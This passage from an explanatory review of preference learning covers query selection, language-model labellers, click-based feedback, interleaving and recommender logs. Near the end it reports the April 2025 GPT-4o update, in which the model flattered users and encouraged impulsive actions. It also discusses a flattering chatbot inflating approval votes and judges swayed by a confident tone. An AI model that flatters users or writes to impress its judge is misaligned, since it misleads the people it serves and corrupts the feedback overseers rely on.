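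On the ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over all of training, compared with 62.6% for the same system without the bonuses and special query selection. Two established methods, RUNE and MRN, averaged 60.8% and 61.6%. These averages include the early part of training, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how well it performs at the end.

Nabail and colleagues choose queries by adding the average predicted chance that the first segment wins to the standard deviation of those predictions. This rule can give high scores to uninformative queries. In the coffee example, query 1 would score 0.75 and query 2 would score 1.06, but a pair on which every model predicts a 99% chance would score 0.99, although its answer would teach almost nothing. They intend the rule to favour segments with high rewards, but the predicted chance depends only on the difference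 between the two segments' rewards, so a pair of bad segments can score just as high. Still, success fell from 76.1% to 69.3% when they removed the rule, and it beat disagreement and entropy sampling on the harder tasks they checked.

The number of queries means little unless we know what else the agent had to learn from. OPRIDE used ten answers on a sweeping task for which UBP2 had a budget of 5,000, but 5% of OPRIDE's recordings came from a program that could already do the task. For hammering a nail, UBP2's budget was 10,000 comparisons, which would take a person about 11 hours at four seconds each, and its average success rate was only 30%. Nabail and colleagues did not test UBP2 with people.

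### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from bystanders. If the robot treats the demonstration as equally informative about everything, it will conclude that bystanders don't matter and will use its first questions to correct that mistake. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct it before the robot starts asking questions.

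Their system sorts the task's features into three groups. For features that the person controlled consistently, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For features that the person seems to have neglected, it discards those estimates and treats every weight as equally plausible. For features that a language model judges irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it sets the weights close to zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features because their weights are still uncertain.

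Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two kitchen scenes, with one or two features neglected. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the corrected starting point gave 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination, but the averages better indicate what a user could expect.

The robot can also explain each question by naming the feature it is unsure about and asking the person to concentrate on it. In simulation, when one feature had been neglected, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then performance declined because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. Adding explanations to the standard method made it worse in the long run.

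Explanations helped when real people answered the questions. Twelve participants each made 80 comparisons, with and without explanations and with both starting points. After ten questions per task, the corrected starting point and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, and each increased the benefit of the other. Participants also found explained questions easier and reported a lower workload. The simulation probably gave a different result because the simulated person already weighs every feature perfectly, so an explanation can only take information away, while real people may overlook the feature a question is about.

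However, participants did not clearly prefer having explanations (p = 0.23). One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing all the features. The study also simplified the robot's task by telling it which feature had been neglected. Participants were assigned goals, so the results show how well they conveyed a given reward, which may differ from how well they would convey their own wishes.

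Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering explained questions and physically guiding the robot's arm, using ratings from 12 other people in an earlier study. On a 100-point scale, physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Excluding physical demand, the workloads were about the same (20.1 and 22.7).

### Getting more comparisons from each answer

Ten ordinary queries use 20 clips and produce ten comparisons. SeqRank, a method from 2023, reuses clips that the person has already judged. It compares each new clip with either the most recent clip or the best one so far, then infers further comparisons by assuming that preferences are transitive. If the new clip beats a clip that had beaten three others, it counts as better than all four.

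If the clips arrive in random order and the person makes no mistakes, this would turn ten answers into about 14 comparisons on average when each new clip is compared with the most recent one, and about 16 when it is compared with the best so far. Over many answers, comparing with the best so far would yield nearly two comparisons per answer. It may also save viewing time, because the person has already seen one of the clips.

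As with rankings, the additional comparisons follow from the direct ones and add no information, although they may help a neural network learn. They also multiply errors, so if a person wrongly picks a new clip over one already preferred to eight others, that one mistake can create nine wrong comparisons. Tests with an error-free teacher would not reveal this problem.

Distinguishability queries, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, aim to make questions easier as well as more informative. The person sees two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to judge, and then picks the better clip in that pair only. If they find the pair A and B easier and prefer A, the system learns that

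$$r(A)-r(B)>|r(C)-r(D)|$$

where r is the reward. This records something about the strength of a preference without a number or a slider.

Skipping the harder pair usually loses little information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better clip 88% of the time if the gap is 2 and 55% of the time if it is 0.2. One answer about the larger gap carries 0.47 bits about which clip is better, and one about the smaller gap carries 0.007. The skipped pair could have shown that its gap is small, but the person's first answer, about which pair is easier, already suggests that. They still have to look at four clips to give that first answer.

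The method depends on the easier pair having the larger gap in reward. This is always true for a program that answers from the reward function, but less certain for people, who may spot a spelling mistake at once and overlook a dangerous medical error. They would then call the spelling pair easier, and the system would learn to weight spelling more heavily than medical accuracy.

### Starting with ratings and moving to comparisons

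Some questions are wasteful because they come too early. For example, comparing the two worst items in a pool doesn't help someone find the best ones. Goldberger and Rudi's method in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the good items with little effort, and comparisons to separate them. It selects a fixed number of items, such as the five best of 100 job applicants, rather than learning a reward function.

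After every answer, the method updates its estimate of each item's quality and the uncertainty around it. It then sets a quality cutoff so that the expected number of items above it equals the number required. For each item, it calculates the expected size of the error from wrongly selecting or excluding it. It then estimates how much each possible rating or comparison would reduce the total expected error, and picks the one with the largest reduction per unit of cost.

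The rule concentrates on items near the cutoff. Suppose two excluded items have estimated qualities 0.1 and 2 below the cutoff, and the uncertainty about each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Their expected errors are 0.35 and 0.008, so the first contributes about 40 times as much to the total. Halving the uncertainty would remove 0.20 of error for the first item and at most 0.008 for the second.

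If a comparison takes 1.6 times as long as a rating, as it did for White and colleagues' participants, it has to reduce the expected error by 1.6 times as much to be chosen. This rule usually favours ratings early on and comparisons once several good items are close together near the cutoff.

Each kind of answer also makes the other more informative. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, a later thumbs-up for B raises the estimate for A as well. Ratings also show how good the whole pool is, which reduces the uncertainty about every item without helping to decide which ones are best. Goldberger and Rudi had to avoid counting this reduction as progress, because that would lead to too many requests for ratings.

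Near the end of the budget, the method switches to a simpler rule that requests whichever answer would most improve the selection if the process then stopped. That rule works badly at the start because it gives no value to an answer that can't change the selection by itself, even if it would show what to ask next. In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, the combined method beat the existing alternatives, though few methods handle both kinds of answer on a small budget. The method would need some changes to train a reward model, because it soon stops asking about the worst items, and an agent must also learn which behaviour is bad.

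### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Most of these tests measure effort by counting queries, which is accurate only if every query takes the same effort. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing analysed, people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest gaps. If a selection method halved the number of questions but picked closer pairs that took longer to answer by that ratio, it would save 21% of the person's time.

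Extra mistakes could cancel the saving. As an illustration, if people are right 90% of the time on random pairs but 75% of the time on the chosen ones, the information about which segment is better falls from 0.53 to 0.19 bits per answer. The system would then need 2.8 times as many answers, which is more than it saved. B-Pref's error-prone teacher could not reveal such an effect because it reverses one answer in ten on every kind of pair.

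A simulated teacher also answers its ten-thousandth question as reliably as its first, using the same reward function throughout. A robot's owner may get tired, or may start to care about smoothness only after the robot has stopped dropping things. The owner's early answers would then describe outdated preferences. None of B-Pref's six teachers changes its reward function, so treating old and new answers alike doesn't hurt a method's results in these tests.

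Many of the simulations use the same formula to generate the answers and to interpret them. Zhou and Biyik's simulated teacher chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, as does Merker and colleagues'. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that regret fitted people's choices between clips better than the sum of rewards did, so estimating information gain from that sum may lead to the wrong questions for real people.

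Researchers could test whether choosing questions saves people time by having the same people answer chosen and random questions for the same amount of time. The human tests here did not quite do this. Merker and colleagues' participants answered chosen questions in all four conditions, and Yang and colleagues' gamers each gave a fixed number of answers, however long they took.

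## Tests of replacing human answers with model judgments and earlier data

A simulated teacher can answer thousands of questions because it has access to the true reward, which nobody can write down for a real household robot or chatbot. A language model can answer as many using only a description of the task. Bai and colleagues introduced this idea in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where they trained a chatbot on a mixture of human and model labels but did not test how the two kinds compared.

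### How a language model labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Their labeller was PaLM 2, then Google's main language model. To compare two summaries of a Reddit post, their system gives PaLM 2 instructions, the post and both summaries, and asks it to explain which summary is better. It then adds the explanation to the prompt and asks for a final answer, "1" or "2". The system reads the probability that PaLM 2 assigns to each digit rather than the answer itself.

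The order of the summaries affects these probabilities, especially in small models. The system therefore queries the model with the summaries in both orders and averages the results. If PaLM 2 gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. These numbers are the weights w_A and w_B in the usual loss, so training pulls the predicted chance of A towards 60% instead of 100%.

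The researchers estimated that a label would cost about $0.06 from a language model, at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, and $0.67 from a person. At those prices, a million comparisons would cost $60,000 instead of $670,000. The researchers trained one language model on each kind of label, and people judged the results:

| | Trained on human labels | Trained on PaLM 2's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
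| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone.

PaLM 2's best labels matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of pairs judged for helpfulness and 72% of pairs judged for harmlessness. The paper compares the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people on the same data. This comparison favors PaLM 2, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident.

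Labels from a much smaller version of PaLM 2 matched human judgments on only 63% of summary pairs. Even so, people preferred the summaries of a model trained on those labels to the starting model's 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the large labeller (p = 0.07). A reward model averages out some of the mistakes in its labels, whether they come from people or programs. This has limits, because in another test the labels that matched human judgments more often produced a significantly better model.

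For robots, the labeller has to understand pictures. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives a vision-language model pairs of images from the agent's practice and a sentence describing the goal, and asks which image is closer to that goal. It then trains a reward model on the answers in the usual way. *CoRe* (Ni, 2026) uses this kind of feedback and reports better results than earlier methods on ten simulated tasks and five with real robots.

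### Having people correct the doubtful labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *RLTHF* that GPT-4o chose the right answer on 74.7% of pairs from Anthropic's HH collection and 78.8% of pairs of Reddit summaries. They wanted to raise these figures by having people correct only the labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better.

To find those labels, they train a reward model on all of GPT-4o's answers and check how well it fits each one. If r is the learned reward, the margin for a pair is

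$$m=r(\text{labelled winner})-r(\text{labelled loser})$$

A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A negative margin means the reward model's scores contradict a label it was trained on, so either the pair is unusual or GPT-4o mislabeled it. The system automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins and asks people about the next most doubtful ones. It then trains a new reward model on the human answers, each counted four times, and the labels with large margins. It leaves out many of the labels in between at first and adds more of them in later rounds.

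The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each collection. Each round, they asked about 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole collection. They stopped after asking about 6% of HH (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of the summaries (about 6,500), then used the final reward model to relabel everything.

| | HH | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after 6–7% human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
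| Win rate of a language model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Same, trained on the corrected labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Same, trained on human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against a model that had learned from example answers but not from comparisons, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

In a test with the smaller GPT-4o mini on HH, five rounds without human labels left accuracy at about 76%, while five rounds with them raised it to 88%. Which pairs people labelled also mattered. With GPT-4o as the labeller, human labels on selected pairs raised accuracy 15.9 times as much on HH as the same number of labels on random pairs, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

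But no people answered questions during the experiment. The "human" answers were labels from the existing collections, which the researchers had altered first. Because both collections contain many annotation errors, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, 25% in HH and 20% in the summaries. This also made the test easier, because the resulting labels followed a pattern that a reward model had already learned. Real annotators would give some answers that don't fit any such pattern.

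The altered labels did produce better language models. On HH, cleaning the original human labels by reversing a quarter of them raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. That gain was larger than the 1.8 points added by replacing GPT-4o's labels with the original human ones.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use similar routing without people. Their system sends cases where the reward model is uncertain to a stronger, more expensive language model.

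### ROVED

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to robot arms. Its system, ROVED, labels most pairs with a small embedding model, which turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. ROVED compares a phrase such as "push and close a window" with each of the 50 images in a segment, adds up the matches, and labels the segment with the higher total as the better one. This takes less than a hundredth of a second, but the labels are poor, and agents trained only on labels from embedding models failed at the tasks.

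ROVED therefore checks each label against its reward model. If p is the chance that the reward model gives to the labelled winner, the disagreement is

$$D=-\ln p$$

When D is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, the reward model gives the labelled winner less than one chance in a thousand, and ROVED reverses the label. When D is below a second threshold, which changes during training, ROVED accepts the label. For example, if that threshold is 1.2, it accepts every label with a p above 0.30. ROVED treats the pairs in between as uncertain and sends a random sample of them to an oracle, the paper's term for a source of reliable answers. After an initial 250 oracle answers, it draws 128 new pairs at regular intervals and sends at most 32 of each batch to the oracle.

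The oracle's answers train both the reward model and two small layers added to the embedding model to adapt its output to the task. These layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without this action prediction, the agent's success rose and then fell, because the oracle had judged early, clumsy behaviour and the embedding model did not generalise to the scenes that a better agent produced.

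The ROVED project page gives the number of oracle answers for four of the eight tasks, beside the number that PEBBLE needed for similar performance:

| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Closing a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Pressing a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 63% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

ROVED's saving rose to 90% when it started the drawer task with an embedding model already adapted to opening a door, which reduced the answers it needed from 5,000 to 2,500. The 90% doesn't count the answers used to learn the door task. *Preference VLM* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports that its method needed 500 answers to learn to open a window after learning to close one, while PEBBLE needed 2,000. Counting both window tasks, it needed 1,500 answers instead of 4,000, a saving of 63%.

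Ghosh and colleagues write that the oracle may be a human or a large vision-language model, but they don't say who or what answered in the main experiments, and they describe no participants. The answers almost certainly came from a program, because PEBBLE's runs on the four tasks in the table, with five repetitions each, would have needed 165,000 answers, or about 183 hours of a person's time at four seconds per answer. *Preference VLM* calls its labels human but describes no participants either.

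A smaller test used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle. ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 Gemini answers as *RL-VLM-F* did with 20,000. Gemini took about five seconds per answer, no faster than the contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues, but a developer can run many copies of Gemini at once.

The time ROVED would save a person is therefore unknown. Some of the pairs it sends for human labeling might be close calls that people also find hard. Others might be easy for people, such as a pair in which a drawer is plainly open but the embedding model misjudges it because of the camera angle.

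### Do models compare better than they score?

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a simulated lunar lander. Each model read short descriptions of what the craft did from some moment onwards, including its speed, engine use and outcome. It scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs, and ranked small groups that started from the same moment. The right answer was the description with the higher reward in the simulation. The 2,046 descriptions formed 6,792 pairs, and the whole test cost less than $12.

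| | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right order from scores | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Right order from rankings | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Right order from direct comparisons | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with tied scores | 47% | 50% |

These figures count a tie as half right, and ties explain much of the gap between scoring and comparing. When tied pairs are excluded, the scores order 63% of pairs correctly for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, not far below the figures for comparisons. But the remaining pairs were probably easier than average, so comparing may still have had an advantage on them.

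Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a zero, together almost half of the total, so its scores often failed to separate two landings or two crashes. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs. People's ratings have the same weakness. Bansal and colleagues found that annotators gave most chatbot answers a 5 or higher out of 7.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues also had PaLM 2 score answers from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which produces finer scores than taking the most likely one and makes exact ties rare. If the model gives an 8 a probability of 60% and a 9 a probability of 40%, the score is 8.4. They used these scores directly as the reward for a summarising model, and people preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those of a model trained on comparisons by the same labeller. The scoring format may not explain this result,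 because the labeller scored new summaries throughout training but compared only early ones.

Tripathi and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant features of an answer swayed a model's pairwise verdicts more easily than its scores. A coarse scale hides small differences, relevant or not, which could explain both this disadvantage of comparing and its advantage. If a model would give two answers a 9, a slightly more confident tone may not change either score, but it can decide which answer wins a direct comparison. Comparisons are therefore the better choice when the small differences are mostly real differences in quality, and scores are safer when one of the answers may have been written to impress the judge.

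Yu's accuracy figures probably understate how well the models judged. When one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the models' judgments matched the simulation's on only 62–66% of pairs. In 76% of those time-outs, the craft was already standing still on both legs. It received no landing bonus in the simulation because its engines were still firing slightly, but the models' instructions required only that the craft come to rest on the pad.

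### Starting from earlier data

The simulated robots in Christiano and colleagues' experiments each needed 700 comparisons, partly because every reward model began with no knowledge of the world. ROVED's transfer from doors to drawers is one way to avoid starting from nothing. *VLP*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, trains a single preference model on comparisons with written task descriptions, then uses it to judge robot-arm tasks. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* starts with a network that already recognises images and uses people's comparisons to teach it which visual details matter. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* extends a handful of labels to unlabelled recordings that are similar according to a video model.

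Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, train most of the agent before collecting any comparisons. Their system learns from recordings without rewards which situations tend to follow from which actions. It summarises each situation as a list of numbers and assumes that any reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. It also learns in advance how to act for many sets of weights.

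The comparisons then only have to identify the right weights. Let b_A and b_B be the average lists for two segments, and z the weights. The chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z\cdot(b_A-b_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but it fits a few hundred numbers instead of a whole network. The loss has only one minimum, so the search can't get stuck on a poor solution. A second stage then adjusts the lists themselves to suit the task.

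With 2,000 comparisons per task, the method scored 763 on average over four tasks for a two-legged walking robot. The best alternative scored 254, and finding the weights without the second stage gave 533. On a four-legged robot, reducing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by about 10%. A person could make 200 comparisons in 13 minutes at four seconds each.

A program gave those answers. With three sets of human comparisons, the method's lead was less consistent. It scored 89 against 75 for the best alternative on one set, 71 against 70 on another, and 70 against 76 on the third.

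Earlier data also help only if they cover the behaviour that people want. In a task where a point moves around a square, the method scored 927 when the goal was in the top left corner and 6 when it was in the bottom right. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to recordings in which the point rarely visited that corner and to short segments that gave little information about it.

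### Errors that more labels don't remove

The main objection to model labels is that the agent learns the labelling model's errors. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback* (2025) warns that vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture, and that the reward model then learns from these descriptions. Its method trains the agent directly on the labels, without a reward model. This removes one step at which errors can grow, but the labels still come from a model and can be wrong.

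Lambert describes human labels as noisy but with little bias, and model labels as less noisy but more biased. Averaging many labels reduces noise but not bias, so a majority vote among five people removes many mistakes, while asking one model five times mostly repeats the model's own. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues sampled several explanations from PaLM 2 for each pair and averaged the resulting labels, agreement with people fell.

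In Yu's experiments, the harm done by wrong answers depended on the kind of error. An agent trained with error-free comparisons scored 262 on a landing task. When a program reversed a quarter of the answers at random, the score fell to 70. The score was 258 when the same number of errors fell mostly on near-ties, and 250 when they came from favouring whichever option appeared first. Language models make both of these less harmful kinds of error, which supports using them. But Yu did not test a steady preference for something irrelevant, such as longer answers. Such a preference would train the agent towards a different goal, and each additional label would make the agent better at achieving it.

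The other part of the objection is that a model can't know what a particular user wants. Routing doubtful pairs to the user may not solve this. Suppose most people are happy for a robot to pass one metre away, but its owner wants two. If a model labels every pair by the usual standard, its labels will be consistent, the reward model will fit them well, and no pair will look doubtful enough to ask the owner about. As a safeguard, the system in *RLTHF* asks the user about a sample of the most confident labels, fewer than one in a thousand, before the main rounds. If the user often disagrees, the developer rewrites the model's instructions. This never happened in the experiments, so the safeguard remains untested.

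Users can also tell the model what they want. Yu told Flash-Lite in plain words that the lander should also finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement the simulation's own reward ignores. In a check before training, Flash-Lite picked the landing on the left in 98% of pairs. But every agent in the first trial crashed every time. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and the descriptions left out the speed and leg contact that would have shown which crash was closer to a landing.

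With those details added, all five agents learned the requirement. Of the attempts that did not end in a crash, 99% finished on the left, compared with 52% for agents trained on the simulation's reward. But only 27% of attempts ended in a landing, compared with 92% for agents that learned from error-free comparisons. Flash-Lite still did little better than chance on pairs of similar crashes, a problem that a developer would miss by testing a model judge only on good behaviour.

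Written instructions also require users to know what they want and describe it. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study could do this for a kitchen robot's speed and distance, but a good backflip is much harder to describe.

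## Logs of search, recommendation and chat systems

All the methods so far ask people for answers, even if only to correct a model's doubtful labels. Search engines, recommenders and chatbots also record what people do in ordinary use, such as which link they open, how soon they return and whether they rephrase a request. A developer who can infer preferences from these logs needs no extra effort from users. Economists use a similar method, called revealed preference, to infer what people want from what they buy. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) applies the idea to clicks.

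### Clicks on search results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested whether a click on a search result amounts to a good rating for that page. They gave 34 students ten questions to answer with Google, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York, and tracked the eye movements of 29 of them. Separate judges then ranked the results of each search by how promising their titles and snippets looked. When two judges each had a preference between two results, they agreed 89.5% of the time.

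The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That could simply mean that Google had put the better result first. To find out, the researchers secretly changed the page for some members of a second group, either swapping the top two results or reversing the whole list. Nobody suspected anything. This table combines the people who saw the normal page with those who saw the top two swapped, and counts the searches in which they clicked exactly one of the two:

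| | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| Judges preferred the first | 34 | 2 |
| Judges found them equal | 20 | 4 |
| Judges preferred the second | 15 | 9 |

Quality clearly influenced the clicks, but most people clicked the first result even when the second was better. Xing's version of the Bradley–Terry formula separates the two effects by adding a fixed position bias to the difference in quality. The odds of clicking the first result were 17 to 1 when it was better and 1.7 to 1 when it was worse. Both figures follow if the position bias multiplies the odds by 5.3 and the difference in quality multiplies or divides them by 3.2. When the results were equally good, the odds were 5 to 1, close to what the bias alone predicts. Position therefore affected clicks more than quality did, although the numbers come from a small group of students.

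Whether people click a result also depends on the other results shown. On the reversed pages, people clicked results that the judges had ranked lower (an average rank of 3.27, against 2.67 on the other pages). A click shows that a result looked better than the alternatives, which may all have been poor.

Joachims and colleagues therefore treat clicks as comparisons. Eye tracking showed that people mostly read from the top down, so someone who clicks the third result has probably seen the second and passed over it. Under the researchers' main rule, a clicked result beats every unclicked result above it. If a person clicks results 1, 3 and 5, then 3 beats 2, and 5 beats 2 and 4. The click on result 1 produces no comparison. This rule reduces the effect of position bias because it counts only choices of a lower result over a higher one.

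The researchers checked this rule and several others against the judges' preferences:

| Rule | Agreement, Google's order | Agreement, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats the unclicked ones above it | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| The last result clicked beats the unclicked ones above it | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| A clicked result beats an unclicked one just below it | 84.1% | 70.0% |
| A later click beats an earlier one | 67.2% | 28.6% |

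The third rule has the highest score on normal pages, but it mostly repeats Google's ranking. Someone who always clicked the first result without looking would score 62.4% on it. The first two rules work just as well when the results are shown in reverse order.

If judges make mistakes independently, the formula used earlier for experts' research reports implies that a judge who agrees with another 89.5% of the time is right about 94% of the time. The free comparisons inferred from clicks match such a judge 80.8% of the time, which implies they are right about 85% of the time. A judge's comparison then carries about 0.69 bits of information about which result is better, and a click-based one about 0.38, so it takes about 1.8 click-based comparisons to replace one from a judge. The real number is probably higher, since several comparisons from the same search aren't independent, but a busy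 search engine can still easily collect enough.

The main rule always favours the lower result, so a system trained on these comparisons could agree with all the data by simply turning every list upside down. A developer can guard against this by sometimes swapping neighbouring results at random. Joachims and colleagues' 2007 article also draws comparisons between the results of successive searches when people rephrase a query, and finds these reasonably accurate too. They link results from different lists that would otherwise not be compared.

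### Merging two rankings

A company usually tests a new ranking system with an A/B test, in which it gives the old system to half its users and the new one to the other half, then compares a measure such as clicks per search. Each user sees only one of the two rankings, so the test has the same weakness as ratings from different people.

Interleaving merges the two lists and shows everyone the result. In a common version, a coin toss decides which system goes first in each round, and each system then adds its highest-ranked page that isn't already in the list. Suppose system A ranks four pages P, Q, R, S, and system B ranks them Q, T, P, U. If A wins the first toss and B the second, the merged list is:

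| Position | Page | Added by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | A |
| 2 | Q | B |
| 3 | T | B |
| 4 | R | A |

B wins a search 2–0 if the person clicks Q and T, and A wins if the person clicks only P. The company counts wins over many searches. The coin toss gives each system the top position equally often, so the position bias cancels out on average.

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, compared eight absolute measures with interleaving on the search engine of arXiv.org, an archive of scientific papers. With the traffic they had, interleaving reliably showed which ranking was better, but none of the absolute measures did. According to *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), their main explanation is that interleaving gives searchers the easier task of expressing only a relative preference.

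Interleaved tests also have a statistical advantage, because people who need a page will click on something whichever list they get. Even reversing Google's results lowered clicks only from 0.80 to 0.64 per search in Joachims and colleagues' experiment, and a normal improvement would change the number far less. If an improvement raises the share of searches with a click from 50% to 51%, an A/B test needs about 78,000 searches for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If half the searches in an interleaved test produce a winner, and the better system wins 55% of those, about 1,600 searches are enough for the same chance.

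Amazon has measured how large the saving is in practice. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. If that refers to the traffic required, interleaving can do in a day what would take an A/B test two months. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* describes 75 more experiments on shopping searches. By 2012, interleaving was already used widely enough for evidence on how well it agrees with other ways of evaluating search to be scattered across several sources. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, by Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, combined that evidence.

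In Hsee's terms, an A/B test uses separate evaluation and interleaving uses joint evaluation. Interleaving might therefore reward differences that nobody would notice if they saw only one list. The Amazon experiments reduce this worry, at least for shopping, because their interleaving results correlated highly with the A/B measures. Interleaving is harder to use outside lists of links. Two essays or two robot movements can't be merged without spoiling them, so a person has to look at both in full.

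### Which viewing history is better?

A video app can record whether someone watches a recommended video, but its owner may care more about whether that person comes back tomorrow. No single recommendation clearly causes the return, so it is hard to write a reward for each one. In *PrefRec*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose comparing stretches of users' histories. A history in which someone visits more and more often is preferred to one in which they visit less and less. A reward model trained on many such pairs, with the same Bradley–Terry formula and loss that Christiano and colleagues used, can learn which recommendations tend to come before the better outcome.

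Xue and colleagues used records of more than 25 million recommendations to about 100,000 users of a short-video platform. They describe the result as a data set for learning from human feedback, but a program made the comparisons. It graded each session from 0 to 5 against the same user's average. If a user averaged 20 requests for videos per session, a session with 50 requests got 50/20, rounded down to 2, and a session with 15 got 0. The program graded return visits in a similar way, so a user who came back after 4 hours instead of the usual 12 got 12/4, or 3. For each of 20,000 pairs of histories, it added up the grades over 100 requests and marked the history with the higher total as preferred.

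The recommender trained on these labels did better than seven alternatives:

| Goal | PrefRec | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sessions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| More frequent visits | 1.77 | 1.14 |
| Both | 1.38 | 1.06 |

The new recommender was scored on old records, without any users trying it. Each score is an average of the same session grades, weighted by how likely the new recommender would have been to make the recorded recommendations. If a user has two sessions graded 0 and 3, and the new recommender would have been three times as likely to make the recommendations in the second, the score is 2.25 instead of the plain average of 1.5. But a session can be long because it was raining, so a higher reweighted score may not mean the recommendations were better.

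The table also gives little evidence about how well comparisons work as a source of rewards. The rival algorithms seem to have learned from the same reward model, so PrefRec's lead probably comes from how it trains the recommender. A more useful test would have trained one recommender on the comparisons and another directly on the grades behind them.

Xue and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could easily supply such labels, and they may be right, since it is easy to tell a rising line from a falling one. But the workers would be judging on the company's behalf, and would see that a user had spent more time on the app without knowing whether the user was glad of it.

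### Thumbs, second attempts and edits

Chatbots collect both ratings and comparisons during ordinary use. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating on a two-class scale, like the good-or-bad ratings in White and colleagues' robot study. A user who asks for another answer and continues with the new one has, in effect, preferred it to the old one. A user who edits a draft before sending it has produced a better and a worse version of the same text. In both cases the later version is always the preferred one, so a reward model might learn to favour whatever usually changes on a second attempt. A user may also ask for another answer just to see an alternative.

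Most people never press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied, but only 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up, while 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The log then shows 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, as if most users were dissatisfied.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes removes this distortion only if people vote at the same rate on both. Suppose a more flattering version satisfies no more users than the old one but makes satisfied users twice as likely to vote. The count goes from 9 up and 10 down to 18 up and 10 down, and the approval rate rises from 47% to 64%, though users think no better of the answers.

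### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discovered how much such signals can matter when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

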